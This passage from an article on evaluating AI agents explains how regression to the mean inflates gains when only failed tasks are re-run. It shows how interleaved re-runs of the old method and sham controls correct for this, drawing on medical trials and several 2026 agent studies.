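In a full plain re-run, recoveries and losses should balance because an item with pass probability p has the same probability, p(1 − p), of changing from fail to pass as from pass to fail. In the example, 15 of the 90 items that passed the first run should fail the second, and 15 of the 110 that failed should pass. In total, 30 of the 200 items (15%) should change outcome, and the false gain in the merged score is half that share, or 7.5 percentage points.

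The equality holds only for the counts, because the two groups differ in size. The expected loss rate is the average of p(1 − p) divided by m, which equals (1 − m)(1 − r). In the example, it is 16.7%, compared with a recovery rate of 13.6%. The two rates always add up to 1 − r.

This sum corresponds to a standard result for continuous measurements. If there is no real effect, a plot of each subject's change against its first score has an expected slope of r − 1, where r is repeatability, according to *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025). On a pass/fail benchmark, the first score is either 0 or 1. Items starting at 0 rise on average by the recovery rate and items starting at 1 fall on average by the loss rate, so the slope of the line between them is minus the sum of the two rates, which is r − 1.

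The losses can also be calculated from pass^k, a measure that some researchers already report. Pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports it for every k from 1 to 5. Since pass^2 is the average of p², the difference between pass^1 and pass^2 is the average of p(1 − p), which is the false gain. A reader who has those two figures can therefore calculate the false gain without the results for individual items. In the example, pass^2 is 37.5%, which is 7.5 points below the true 45%, and the merged score is 7.5 points above it.

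Counting only the recoveries can also make a statistical test give the wrong result. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two agents on the same items. It uses only the items on which the outcomes differ. To calculate the test statistic, the evaluator takes the difference between the number of recoveries and the number of losses, subtracts 1, squares the result and divides by the total of recoveries and losses. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 15 recoveries and 15 losses, the statistic is 0.03, so the test correctly shows no evidence of a change. If the evaluator never re-runs the passes and enters zero losses, the statistic becomes 13.1, and a plain re-run would appear to be a highly significant improvement.

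Even with both halves of the data, the numbers of recoveries and losses will rarely match exactly. In the example, the number of recoveries has a standard deviation of about 3.4, so any number from 9 to 21 would be unremarkable. The difference between recoveries and losses has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a full plain re-run could easily gain or lose five items overall with no change in the model.

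### How the result fits with work on binomial data

The recovery formula is a case of the general rule for regression to the mean, although most statistical work on the subject concerns continuous measurements such as blood pressure, and Wilson found very little on other kinds of data in 2016. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination* (Linden, 2026) gives the expected return for people selected by a cutoff as σ(1 − ρ)λ(z), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two measurements, and λ(z) depends on how extreme the cutoff is. The product σλ(z) is the average distance between the selected group and the population mean, and the group should move back by a fraction 1 − ρ of that distance. A failed set scores 0, so its distance from the mean is m. The correlation between two plain runs is r, so the expected return is again m(1 − r).

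Linden's formula assumes bell-shaped scores, so it isn't safe to use directly on passes and failures. With the example's mean, variance and correlation, and a cutoff that selects the lowest 55% of scores, it gives a recovery of about 11%, but the true figure is 13.6%. The estimate is too low because a bell curve places many of the selected scores just below the cutoff, whereas every failed item scores 0.

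Khan and Olivier derived formulas for regression to the mean in counts of successes in *Regression to the mean for the bivariate binomial distribution* (2019). A single pass/fail run is the simplest such count, with one trial per item. They allow the correlation r between the two measurements to be negative, and find that regression to the mean is more severe when it is. A negative r would raise the expected gain, m(1 − r), above the ceiling of m. This cannot happen in a plain re-run that meets the assumptions, because the covariance between two independent runs of the same item is v, which is a variance and cannot be negative.

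The recovery rate can exceed the ceiling when the retry prompt reveals the first result, as with the yes/no questions in the previous section. A model that guesses at random and then switches every wrong answer recovers 100% of its failures with an overall pass rate of 50%. A recovery rate above the ceiling is therefore evidence that something changed between the runs, but the change may be leaked information rather than a better method.

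When an intervention has a real effect, the total change in the selected group is the sum of regression to the mean and that effect, as Khan's thesis, *Quantification and Estimation of Regression to The Mean for Bivariate Distributions*, explains. For binomial data, however, Khan shows that subtracting regression to the mean from the total change gives a biased estimate of the intervention's effect, because the true scores and the errors depend on each other.

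Subtracting the chance gain from a merged score also gives the wrong answer if an evaluator treats the remainder as the gain on the whole benchmark. Suppose a new prompt raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 on the 60 uncertain items in the example and changes nothing else. A full run with that prompt would score 54%, a real gain of 9 points. Re-testing only the failures would recover 24 of them and give a merged score of 57%, an apparent gain of 12 points. Subtracting the 7.5 points expected from chance leaves 4.5, half the real gain. The other half would come from the 30 uncertain items that passed the first time. On a second run, 24 of those should pass with the new prompt and only 15 with the old one, but re-testing only the failures leaves them out.

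## How to run the old method again as a control

An evaluator who doesn't know r can measure the chance recoveries directly by rerunning the old method on the failed items alongside the new method. Both methods then run on the same mix of difficult items and items that failed by chance, so regression to the mean adds the same amount to both recovery rates. The difference between the two rates estimates the new method's effect on those items.

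### The procedure

1. Freeze the failed set. Before any re-test, list every item that failed the first run, or a random sample of them, and don't add or drop items afterwards. Fix the new method and the number of attempts at the same time.
2. Run both methods on every listed item from a clean start. The first run can't serve as the control.
3. Give both methods the same number of attempts, token budget, stopping rule, sampling settings and grader.
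4. Interleave the runs. For each item, choose at random which method goes first, and run the two close together in time.
5. Subtract the old method's recovery rate from the new method's.

Freezing the set prevents an evaluator from dropping awkward items after seeing the results. Agarwal and Jain (2026) went further than most in *FIRE*, a test of added instructions for command-line agents. Before the first attempt, they recorded a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file) of the task list, the randomised schedule and the source code of every method.

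Matching the resources of the two methods is harder when the new one uses more by design. An agent prompted to check its work will use more tokens, and that extra work may be how the prompt helps. Both methods should then have the same token limit, even if the old one rarely reaches it. Attempts made inside a scaffold also count toward the number each method is allowed, and both methods must choose among their attempts in the same way.

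Interleaving runs of the old and new methods protects the comparison from changes in the service. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested warnings that software attaches to an agent's tool results, using the same 57 tasks in two successive experiments. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero, the agent without warnings completed 12 tasks in the first experiment and 17 in the second. With a warning on every result, it completed 20 and then 19. Comparing the later 19 with the earlier 12 gives a gain of 12 percentage points, but the gain over the 17 from the same experiment was under 4 points. The rise from 12 to 17 could be due to chance or a change in the service. Interleaving protects only against service changes, so more runs are needed to reduce chance variation.

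A service can change without the evaluator knowing. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran a small Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Repeating the same run changed 1.3% of the outcomes. Changing the hardware or serving software, which in theory makes no difference, changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Those changes went in both directions and hardly affected accuracy. But compressing the model's weights to 4 bits changed 12.6% of outcomes and cut accuracy by 1.7 points. If a provider did this after the old method's runs but before the new method's, the evaluator would wrongly attribute the drop in accuracy to the new method.

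Interrupted runs can disrupt even a careful schedule. Agarwal and Jain randomised the order of their conditions, but the provider's rate limits stopped many attempts in the second of two rounds. Before rerunning these, they fixed a rule that kept every fair original attempt and otherwise used the first fair attempt from the reruns. The rule stopped them from choosing between results, but it undid some of the interleaving. For the old method, 25 of the 30 second-round results came from the original runs, while all 30 for the new method came from later reruns.

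### Control groups and second baselines

Medical researchers have two remedies for regression to the mean. One is to include a control group of patients who are selected in the same way but don't receive the treatment. The other is to measure the same patients again after selection but before treatment, and use this second baseline as the starting point instead of the extreme first score.

Lynch, Wajnberg and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation Science Workshop*, describe a New York clinic that had neither. It treated patients who were often in hospital. Among the 94 who met its criteria for heavy use, mean admissions fell from 2.4 in the six months before enrolment to 1.1 in the six months after. Among the 77 who didn't, the mean fell from 0.7 to 0.5. The clinic may have helped, but regression to the mean would also produce a larger fall in the group that started with more admissions.

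In a commentary published with the study, Sunil Kripalani suggests two ways the clinic could have found out. It could have randomly assigned patients to the clinic or to usual care. This would have accounted for anything else that changed over time, such as natural recovery or a new hospital policy, but half the patients would have missed out on the clinic's care. Or it could have selected the patients, recorded their admissions for another 6 to 12 months as a second baseline, and only then begun treatment. Every patient would eventually have received care, but the clinic couldn't have separated its effect from other changes after that baseline.

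Kripalani also describes a combination in which a random half of the patients start at once and the rest start later. The second group is a control while it waits and has a fresh baseline when it starts. *Hotspotters Project*, the protocol for a Dutch trial with a similar staggered start, includes waits of two to eight months. Its investigators expect regression to the mean to be easier to observe over the longer waits.

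For a model with fixed weights, re-running the old method on the same items gives a second baseline. If the evaluator interleaves this re-run with the new method's runs, it also serves as a control group, because both methods run under the same service conditions. A re-run from a month earlier would be only a second baseline.

The closest medical equivalent is a crossover trial, in which each patient receives the treatment and the control in separate periods. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, point out two difficulties with this design in pain studies. A patient who joins during a flare may improve more in the first period than in the second, and some treatments have effects that carry over into the next period. These difficulties don't apply to an agent that starts each run afresh.

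#### The Camden trial

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey ran a well-known programme for patients with very high hospital use. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients after discharge, arranged medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. According to MIT News' *In health care, does “hotspotting” make patients better?*, previous reports on programmes like this had focused on a roughly 40% fall in readmissions, without comparing the patients with similar patients outside the programmes.

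Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. To enrol, patients also had to have been admitted at least once in the previous six months. The share with an earlier admission was therefore 100%, just as a model's first-run score on the items it failed is always 0%.

In the six months after discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group returned to hospital. Without the control group, the programme's result would have looked like a 38-point improvement. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the researchers estimated that the programme raised the readmission rate by 0.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61).

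A before-and-after comparison could also have led to the opposite conclusion. Relative to the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the programme group's chance of admission rose by 29 points. In both groups, admissions rose sharply in the six months before enrolment and fell rapidly afterwards, so the result depended on which period served as the baseline.

The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the confidence interval includes reductions of up to 6 points. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, later found lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among patients who took part more. Three of the five researchers worked for the Coalition. Their analysis also needs assumptions that the original comparison doesn't, because nobody randomised how much each patient took part. If a new method activates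 on only some items, an evaluator could similarly analyse those items separately, but the main result should still include every item in the frozen set.

### The 200-item example with a real effect

Suppose a new method raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 on the 60 middle items in the earlier example, and from 0 to 0.4 on ten of the 80 impossible ones. On the other 130 items, p stays the same. The table shows the expected passes if the evaluator runs both methods on all 200 items.

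| Items | First run | Passes, old method again | Passes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 middle items | Failed | 15 | 18 |
| 10 impossible items that become possible | Failed | 0 | 4 |
| 70 other impossible items | Failed | 0 | 0 |
| **Failed set (110)** | | **15** | **22** |
| 30 middle items | Passed | 15 | 18 |
| 60 items with p = 1 | Passed | 60 | 60 |
| **All 200** | | **90** | **100** |

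An evaluator with no control would add all 22 recoveries to the first-run passes and report a gain of 11 points, from 45% to 56%. But re-running the old method recovers 15 items, so only 7 of the 22 recoveries are due to the new method. Those 7 add 6.4 points to the recovery rate and 3.5 points to the full score.

A full run with the new method would score 50%, a real gain of 5 points. As in the earlier example of a prompt that raised p to 0.8, the 1.5-point shortfall comes from the 30 middle items that passed the first run. The new method should pass 18 of them and the old one 15, a difference of three passes. The ten items that become possible don't add to the shortfall, because they all failed the first time.

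If the new method changes an item's pass probability from p to p′, the full gain is the average of p′ − p over all items. An item enters the failed set with probability 1 − p, so the controlled gain, as a share of the full score, is the average of (1 − p)(p′ − p). The controlled gain therefore leaves out the average of p(p′ − p). This omission is small if the new method mainly solves items that the old one almost never passed, and large if it mainly raises the pass probability of items that the old one usually passed.

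The new method's effect on items left out of the re-test can also be negative. If it lowered p from 1 to 0.9 on the 60 items the model always passed, the full gain would fall to 2 points, while the controlled gain would still be 3.5. The evaluator should report the 3.5 points as a gain on failed items only, since measuring the effect on the whole benchmark requires running the full item set.

### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

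With one run per method, each failed item produces a pair of outcomes. In the example, 9 of the 110 items should pass under both methods, 82 should fail under both, 13 should pass only under the new method, and 6 should pass only under the old method.

McNemar's test uses only the 19 items where the outcomes differ. In the earlier calculation, each pair consisted of the first run and a re-run, but here both outcomes come from new runs. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that treats each differing item as a coin toss. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 13 or more of the 19 items favouring the new one would be 8.4%. Allowing for an equally lopsided result in the other direction doubles this to 17%. A typical experiment of this size would therefore not be enough to establish a real effect.

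In one experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah tested an agent on 50 simulated retail tasks with deliberately corrupted order data. The agent passed 35 tasks with their warnings and 35 without. It passed nine tasks only with the warnings and nine only without them, so the test showed no difference. If they had counted only the tasks that failed without the warnings and passed with them, the warnings would have appeared to fix 60% of the 15 failures.

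The 82 items that both methods fail do not affect the test. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items whose outcome is unlikely to change, because running them takes compute without helping to detect a difference. To find such items in one benchmark, they ran the original model ten times with random sampling, and 5,604 of about 12,000 questions had the same outcome every time. Removing these items makes sense for their purpose of checking whether a compressed model has got worse, but it would be risky for measuring uplift, because a new method may solve items that the old one always fails. In the example, 4 of the 7 extra recoveries come from such items.

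#### Why repeats of one item are not independent

Running each item several times reduces the noise, but repeats of one item don't count as separate items. Suppose a new prompt raises the chance of passing from 0 to 1 on a single item in a failed set, and every other item stays at 0. Five runs per method would produce five pairs that favour the new prompt and none that favour the old one. A coin-toss test on those pairs would give a probability of 3.1%, which looks significant even though all five pairs come from the same item.

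The evaluator should average each method's runs on each item, then treat the difference between the two averages as a single observation. Bootstrapping by item can then give a confidence interval. Software draws 110 items at random from the failed set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the average difference for that sample and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. If only one item has improved, about 37% of the samples will leave it out, so the interval will include zero.

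A sign-flip test can provide the significance level. If the methods are equivalent, swapping their labels on an item should change only the sign of the difference. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one. Agarwal and Jain used both techniques, after averaging each method's two attempts at each task.

Five runs per method would make the 200-item example much clearer. The expected difference is still 7 items, provided the evaluator averages the five runs instead of counting an item as passed if it passes in any one of them.

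| Runs per method | Expected difference | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval, in points of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 items | 4.3 items | −0.7 to 7.7 |
| 5 | 7 items | 2.2 items | 1.3 to 5.7 |

Each further repeat would reduce the standard error by less. Even with unlimited runs it would be about 1.2 items, because the new method helps some items more than others, and another sample of failures might contain more or fewer of the ones it helps. Only a larger failed set would reduce that part of the uncertainty. The control in this example would take 550 runs and cost about $11 at the two cents per retry that Ye and colleagues paid.

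### Plain re-runs and sham changes

Re-running the old method estimates how much of the improvement comes from a second attempt alone, but it can't identify which part of a new method helped. An agent might do better because of an instruction's content, or only because the interruption made it keep working. To separate these effects, an evaluator can test a sham change that has the form of the new method without its useful content, such as an uninformative prompt of the same length or a generic warning that appears at the same moments.

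A sham works like a placebo. Chen and colleagues recommend trials in which one group receives the treatment, one receives a placebo and one receives nothing. The difference between the placebo and untreated groups estimates the effect of expectations and attention, and the difference between the treated and placebo groups estimates the effect of the treatment. All three groups regress to the mean, so neither difference includes that regression.

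An evaluator needs a sham to show that particular instructions caused an improvement, but not to show that a method raises the pass rate. The sham shouldn't replace the plain re-run of the old method, because its uninformative text may distract the model and lower the pass rate. A new method could then beat the sham and still be no better than the old method.

#### Instructions at the right moment

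Agarwal and Jain used both kinds of control. They studied an agent's failures and wrote instructions for software to insert when the agent reached a similar situation. For example, if the agent starts a server that will shut down when its session ends, the software inserts an instruction to restart the server separately and check that it responds. In the sham control, the software inserted general review text of similar length at the same moments. In two further conditions, they told the agent to verify or reconsider its work on every task.

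The table covers the 14 tasks to which the instructions applied, each attempted twice per condition. The model was the mid-priced one of three in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A program could classify 24 attempts per condition from the command log, and the last column counts those in which the agent did what the real instructions specified.

| Condition | Passed | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 11 of 28 | 11 of 24 |
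| Real instructions | 17 of 28 | 22 of 24 |
| Sham at the same moments | 10 of 28 | 13 of 24 |
| Verify every task | 11 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Reconsider every task | 12 of 28 | 12 of 24 |

The sham interrupted the agent in 26 of the 28 attempts and the real instructions did so in 25, so interruption alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The real instructions beat the sham by 25 points, with a bootstrap interval from 7 to 46. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the two techniques can disagree when there are so few tasks. The gain over the old method was 21 points, with a p-value of 0.032, but the researchers had named the sham comparison as their main test in advance. Most of the sham's second-round results also came from the same reruns as the real instructions' results, so service changes are less likely to have distorted the sham comparison.

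Sixteen of the experiment's tasks served as a check because the real instructions never appeared on them, which made the two conditions identical in practice. On these tasks, the agent passed 21 of 32 attempts in one condition and 20 of 32 in the other. But when Agarwal and Jain compared runs from different dates on the 14 relevant tasks, the instructions appeared to add 10 passes rather than 6, though numbers this small could easily differ by chance.

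The result has other limits. The tasks came from the same pool the researchers had used to develop the instructions, so the result may not carry over to new tasks. Two of the real rules blocked a command, whereas the sham only gave advice at those points. Both researchers are co-founders of the company that makes the software.

#### Warnings that contained more than a warning

Panthi and Abdelfattah's software compares each tool result with rules such as "prices must be positive". If a result breaks a rule, the software attaches a message that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. In tasks with deliberately inserted faults, these messages raised completions from 35 to 90 out of 320 across four models. The researchers randomised and interleaved the runs with and without messages.

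They then tested which part of the message mattered. In one experiment, they replaced the description with a generic caution and attached it either to the faulty result or, as a sham, to the next normal one. Across two models, agents completed 33 of 114 tasks with the correctly timed caution, 32 with the mistimed one and 26 with none. Both versions still listed the alternative tools, so even the sham gave the agent useful information, and the small gain over no caution may not mean that any warning helps.

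A follow-up attached the caution to every result, with or without the list. Agents completed 43 of 114 tasks with the caution and the list, 30 with the caution alone and 29 with no caution. The list raised completions by 11.4 percentage points (p = 0.028), and the caution alone made almost no difference. These experiments could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more, so the caution or its timing could still have a smaller benefit.

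The researchers found the problem with the list only when they audited the first experiment after running it. Anyone designing a sham should check everything the model could learn from it, including tool names, before running it.

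## What plain re-runs of failed tasks have recovered in published studies

Five studies from 2026 re-ran tasks that models had failed, without the new method each study was testing. These re-runs recovered between 7% and 68% of the failures. Two of the studies repeated the first run exactly, so chance should explain their recoveries. The other three changed the prompt or the sampling settings, which makes their results harder to interpret.

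### Re-runs that changed nothing

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a way to rescue a simulated robot arm during a failing attempt. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm. When software flagged the arm as stalled, a small neural network took over for 40 steps and then handed control back. For each of four tasks, the researchers ran three pairs of attempts from each of 324 starting scenes, for a total of 972 pairs per task. Each pair had one attempt with the correction and one without. As a control, the researchers compared repeated uncorrected attempts on the same scene.

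Three uncorrected attempts at the same scene produced both successes and failures on 60% of scenes in a task where the robot arm hits a block with a hammer, and on 39% to 51% of scenes in the other three tasks. When the researchers also fixed the random numbers used for sampling, all three attempts agreed on every one of 100 hammer scenes, so the variation came entirely from the model's sampling.

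The recovery rate can be calculated from this disagreement and the overall failure rate. If an item passes each run with probability p, three runs all pass with probability p³ and all fail with probability (1 − p)³, so they disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). The false gain from one plain re-run is the average of p(1 − p) across items, which is a third of the disagreement rate. For the hammer task, the disagreement rate is 60%, so the false gain is 20 points. The model failed 46% of its attempts, and 20 divided by 46 gives a recovery rate of about 43%. The paper's control gives 43.2%, but both figures come from the same attempts, so their agreement confirms only the arithmetic. The same calculation works for any study that reports the failure rate and how often three runs disagree.

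In the bug-fixing experiment by Ye and colleagues, the plain retry was also an exact repeat, and it fixed 54 of gpt-5.4-mini's 181 failures (29.8%). The researchers then ran the same 75 tasks with the larger gpt-5.4, which passed 365 of 450 first attempts. A plain retry fixed 37 of its 85 failures (43.5%). In a later session, they repeated the plain retry on most of the smaller model's failures and all of the larger model's, and it fixed 28% and 48% respectively. The recovery rate measured on the same failures can therefore differ by several percentage points between sessions.

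Sampling may not be the only cause of such variation. Sheng and colleagues ran the same 324 pairs of hammer attempts in eleven rounds with identical code, and the uncorrected pass rate varied by 14.5 points. Sampling alone would produce a range of about 9 points if the attempts were independent, and somewhat more with three attempts per scene. The researchers saw no trend over time and did not identify a cause. Variation this large is a strong reason to interleave runs of the old and new methods.

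### Re-runs that also changed the prompt or the settings

*Repair or Resample?* tested three multi-agent frameworks, in which several language-model agents divide up a job, on 200 web tasks each. All three used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 first runs, 536 failed. The researchers re-ran each failure up to three times, stopping at the first pass, and recovered 37 (6.9%). At least one of these passed by guessing, without the required evidence. The prompt for the re-runs mentioned an earlier "failed or uncertain attempt", so they were not strictly plain.

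The same researchers also re-ran 54 tasks that had succeeded the first time, with three attempts at each. Of the 162 attempts, 85 (52%) failed, which is a very high rate for a model at temperature zero. At least one attempt failed on 39 of the 54 tasks.

The losses and recoveries don't balance as they should. At a loss rate of 52%, one re-run of the 64 passes would lose about 34 of them, and one re-run of the 536 failures should recover about the same number. But the researchers needed up to three re-runs per failure to recover 37. One possible reason is that conditions were worse the second time, which would increase the losses and reduce the recoveries. For example, Wikipedia's servers answered a request in one original run but rejected it for exceeding the rate limit when the researchers replayed that run.

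Technical faults may also have contributed, since the researchers counted runs that ended in an error as failures. Their log contains 1,021 API calls for the re-runs, but there must have been at least 1,534 attempts, so either the log missed some calls or some attempts ended before making one. The 6.9% could therefore be lower than the frameworks would recover by chance under stable conditions.

The highest recovery rate comes from Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*. They had a 7-billion-parameter code model write Python programs to make a simulated robot arm lift or stack cubes. Of the 360 programs, 68 succeeded (18.9%). They kept 252 of the failures for the main test and allowed up to five retries on each, resetting the scene every time. Retries without feedback recovered 172 of the 252 (68.3%).

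This is slightly more than chance alone should produce. With a first-run pass rate of 18.9%, five retries should recover at most 64.9% of failures, and only if every scene is equally hard. The scenes probably differ in difficulty, because a larger model in the same study lifted the cube on all 80 of its first attempts but stacked cubes on only 105 of 160. In a second experiment with 700 new scenes, retries without feedback recovered 66.7% of the failures, against an expected maximum of 65.7%.

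Both excesses are small enough to be luck, but the prompts also differed. The first prompt ended with a short request for a program, which the retry prompt replaced with a longer one that included reminders such as not to import anything. This may have helped, although another control that repeated more of the rules recovered only 61.1%. The 68.3% is best read as the result of five more attempts with a slightly different prompt.

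In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, small code models made their first attempt at each programming problem at temperature zero, then up to eight retries at temperature 0.8. Retries at temperature zero would have returned the same failing program every time. At the higher temperature and with no feedback, a model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered about 69 of 164 failures (42%). That figure includes the effects of both changing the temperature and sampling again, so the first-run pass rate doesn't set an upper limit on it.

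### Why the recovery rates range so widely

The table compares the studies and gives recovery as a percentage of the failed tasks. For the two bug-fixing models, the new method is the prompt addition that worked best, and for the two code-writing studies it is feedback about the failure.

| Task | First-run pass rate | Retries per failure | Recovered without the new method | Recovered with the new method |
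|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, hammer | 54.0% | 1 | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| Robot arm, rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 1 | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Robot arm, place on the left | 38.3% | 1 | 20.8% | 22.5% |
| Robot arm, place on the right | 34.0% | 1 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Bug fixing, gpt-5.4-mini | 59.7% | 1 | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Bug fixing, gpt-5.4 | 81.1% | 1 | 43.5% | 54.1% |
| Multi-agent web tasks | 10.7% | Up to 3 | 6.9% | 20.1%, in one attempt |
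| Robot-control code | 18.9% | Up to 5 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| Programming problems, 1.5B model | 56.6% | Up to 8 | 42% | 28% |

Recovery rates vary partly because some tasks have more repeatable results than others. The robot arm's QR code task and gpt-5.4-mini's bug fixes had almost the same first-run pass rate, but a single re-run recovered 43.3% of the failures on the QR code task and 29.8% of those on the bug fixes. Since the expected recovery rate is m(1 − r), these figures imply a repeatability, r, of about 0.29 for the robot arm and 0.50 for the bug fixes. The robot arm's failures were more often bad luck than the coding agent's, which more often came from bugs it could rarely fix.

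The share of failures recovered depends just as much on difficulty. The left-hand placing task and gpt-5.4's bug fixes both had an r of about 0.46, but the robot passed 38.3% of its first attempts and recovered 20.8% of its failures, while gpt-5.4 passed 81.1% and recovered 43.5%. If repeatability stays the same, the recovered share rises in proportion to the pass rate, even though the tasks a stronger model still fails are harder. An evaluator who measured chance recovery on an older model and applied that figure to a better one would probably set the baseline too low.

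The number of attempts explains much of the 68.3% for robot-control code. If every retry had the same chance of success, a chance of only about 20%, close to the first-run pass rate, would produce 68.3% over five retries. The same calculation for the web tasks gives 2.4% per retry, less than a quarter of the first-run pass rate. The frameworks could probably almost never complete most of the failed web tasks, at least under the conditions of the re-runs.

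These differences are too large for an evaluator to use a recovery rate from another study. Even within one study, with the same model and the same control, the rate on the hammer task was twice the rate on the two placing tasks.

### Which new methods did better than another attempt

On the hammer task, the correction for the robot arm recovered 63.5% of failures, which is above the ceiling set by the first-run pass rate of 54.0%. The gap is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. On the other three tasks, the correction's recovery rate was well below the ceiling, and Sheng and colleagues could not distinguish it from the rate for a plain re-run. On the QR code task, a plain re-run fixed 43% of failures and the correction fixed 41%, which they could have reported as the correction's effect if they had not run the control.

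Sheng and colleagues also ran the correction on scenes that the uncorrected model had passed, to measure its effect on the whole hammer task. It raised the pass rate by 13.5 points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). Simply adding the recoveries to the first-run passes would have shown a gain of 29 points, from 54% to 83%. A controlled re-test of the failures alone would have shown a gain of about 9.4 points. The other 4.1 points came from the first-run passes, of which 29.1% failed with the correction, compared with 36.8% on a plain re-run.

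This is good evidence of a real effect in the simulator, but the neural network may not be the cause. A simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position gained 14.9 points with the same stall detector and 15.3 points with a timer. The researchers detected no difference between the scripts and the network. Merely pausing the arm changed the pass rate by less than 2 points, so the interruption alone was not enough. Restarting the whole attempt would gain more if the system could recognise a failure and reset the scene. The researchers calculated from the 43.2% recovery rate that this would add about 19.9 points. They tested only one model and no physical robot.

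The study's own results also appear to show regression to the mean. One alternative version of the network gained 11.4 points on the first third of the scenes for the right-hand placing task. When the researchers followed this up on the other two thirds, it gained 3.1 and 2.8 points.

The targeted intervention in *Repair or Resample?* also did better than chance on failures. Software looked for a suspicious step in the failed run, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error. It then replayed the run up to that step, told the agent what looked wrong and let it continue. This recovered 108 of the 536 failures (20.1%) in one attempt, nearly twice the ceiling of 10.7%. The software had no access to the correct answer or the grader's verdict, so leaked information is unlikely to explain the result.

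Two other controls rule out replay itself as the cause of the gain. With a general instruction to check the step, replaying from a random step recovered 3.7% of failures and replaying from the last step recovered 1.3%. The targeted method recovered 96 failures that the random-step method did not, and missed 8 that the random-step method recovered. The study did not test the choice of step separately from the advice given at that step, so either could explain the gain.

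The reported results for the intervention cover only failed runs. The software found a suspicious step in all 536, and it might also find one in many successful runs, so the effect on the full set of tasks is unknown.

In the same study, when the researchers showed the agents their failed answer and asked them to reflect on it, the agents recovered 23 failures (4.3%) within three attempts. Adding a critic's instructions recovered 20 (3.7%). Re-runs without this feedback recovered 37. Without that control, an evaluator could have credited the feedback with the recoveries. The differences were not statistically significant in any of the three frameworks, so the feedback may not have been harmful, but there is no sign that it helped.

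#### A real gain with a different cause

Aphale and Singh found that feedback helped the model recover more failures. After each failure, their software chose a short piece of advice based on the type of error, for example to grasp the object before lifting it. With this advice, the model recovered 85.3% of the 252 failures within five retries, 17.1 percentage points more than without it (95% interval 9.9 to 24.2). Both sets of retries had the same closing instruction, so the difference in wording from the first prompt doesn't affect this comparison.

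But the advice didn't need to match the failure. The model recovered 86.1% both with advice meant for a different type of error on the same task and with one fixed piece of advice per task. It seems to have benefited from general guidance about the task, which an evaluator could have supplied before the first attempt.

The researchers tested this on 700 new scenes. With the guidance in the prompt from the start, the model passed 36.9% of its first attempts, compared with 19.3% with the standard prompt. The scenes were not chosen because the model had failed them, so regression to the mean cannot explain the difference. However, the guided prompt also included the longer closing instruction, and the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the guidance.

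Repeated attempts still had a larger effect than the guidance did on a single attempt. Without feedback, the share of the same 700 scenes solved rose from 19.3% after one attempt to 73.1% after six.

The advice could also reduce recovery. On a task where the arm had to fit a nut, the right grasp was at the rim, but the advice was to grasp the centre. The model recovered 33 of 40 failures with the advice and 39 of 40 without it. On cube stacking, a 32-billion-parameter model recovered the same 52 of 55 failures with or without the advice. In another version of the method, the model was shown its failed program and asked to edit it. This recovered only 21.4% of the 252 failures.

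*Try Again, Don't Look Back* shows the same reversal on a larger set of tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of problems on the first attempt. Up to eight retries with the failed program and its test output in the prompt raised the total to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. With neither in the prompt, up to eight retries raised the total to 74.9%, so including the feedback lowered it by 6.1 points (p = 0.006). Both kinds of retry used the same temperature, so the change in settings after the first attempt does not explain this difference.

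#### A gain that is still uncertain

Ye and colleagues tested four additions to the retry prompt on gpt-5.4-mini's 181 failures. The gains are in percentage points over the plain retry, which recovered 29.8% of those failures.

| Added to the prompt | Failures fixed | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the failed attempt | 39.2% | 9.4 | −0.5 to 18.9 |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 7.2 | −2.3 to 17.4 |
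| Digest of the test errors | 35.4% | 5.5 | −1.2 to 12.8 |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 9.9 | 1.5 to 19.1 |

All four gains are positive, but only the last interval excludes zero, and it is not corrected for multiple comparisons. After correction, the p-value for the lesson and digest together was 0.17. The replication with gpt-5.4 found a similar gain for the transcript, 10.6 points, with an even wider interval of −8.9 to 29.3.

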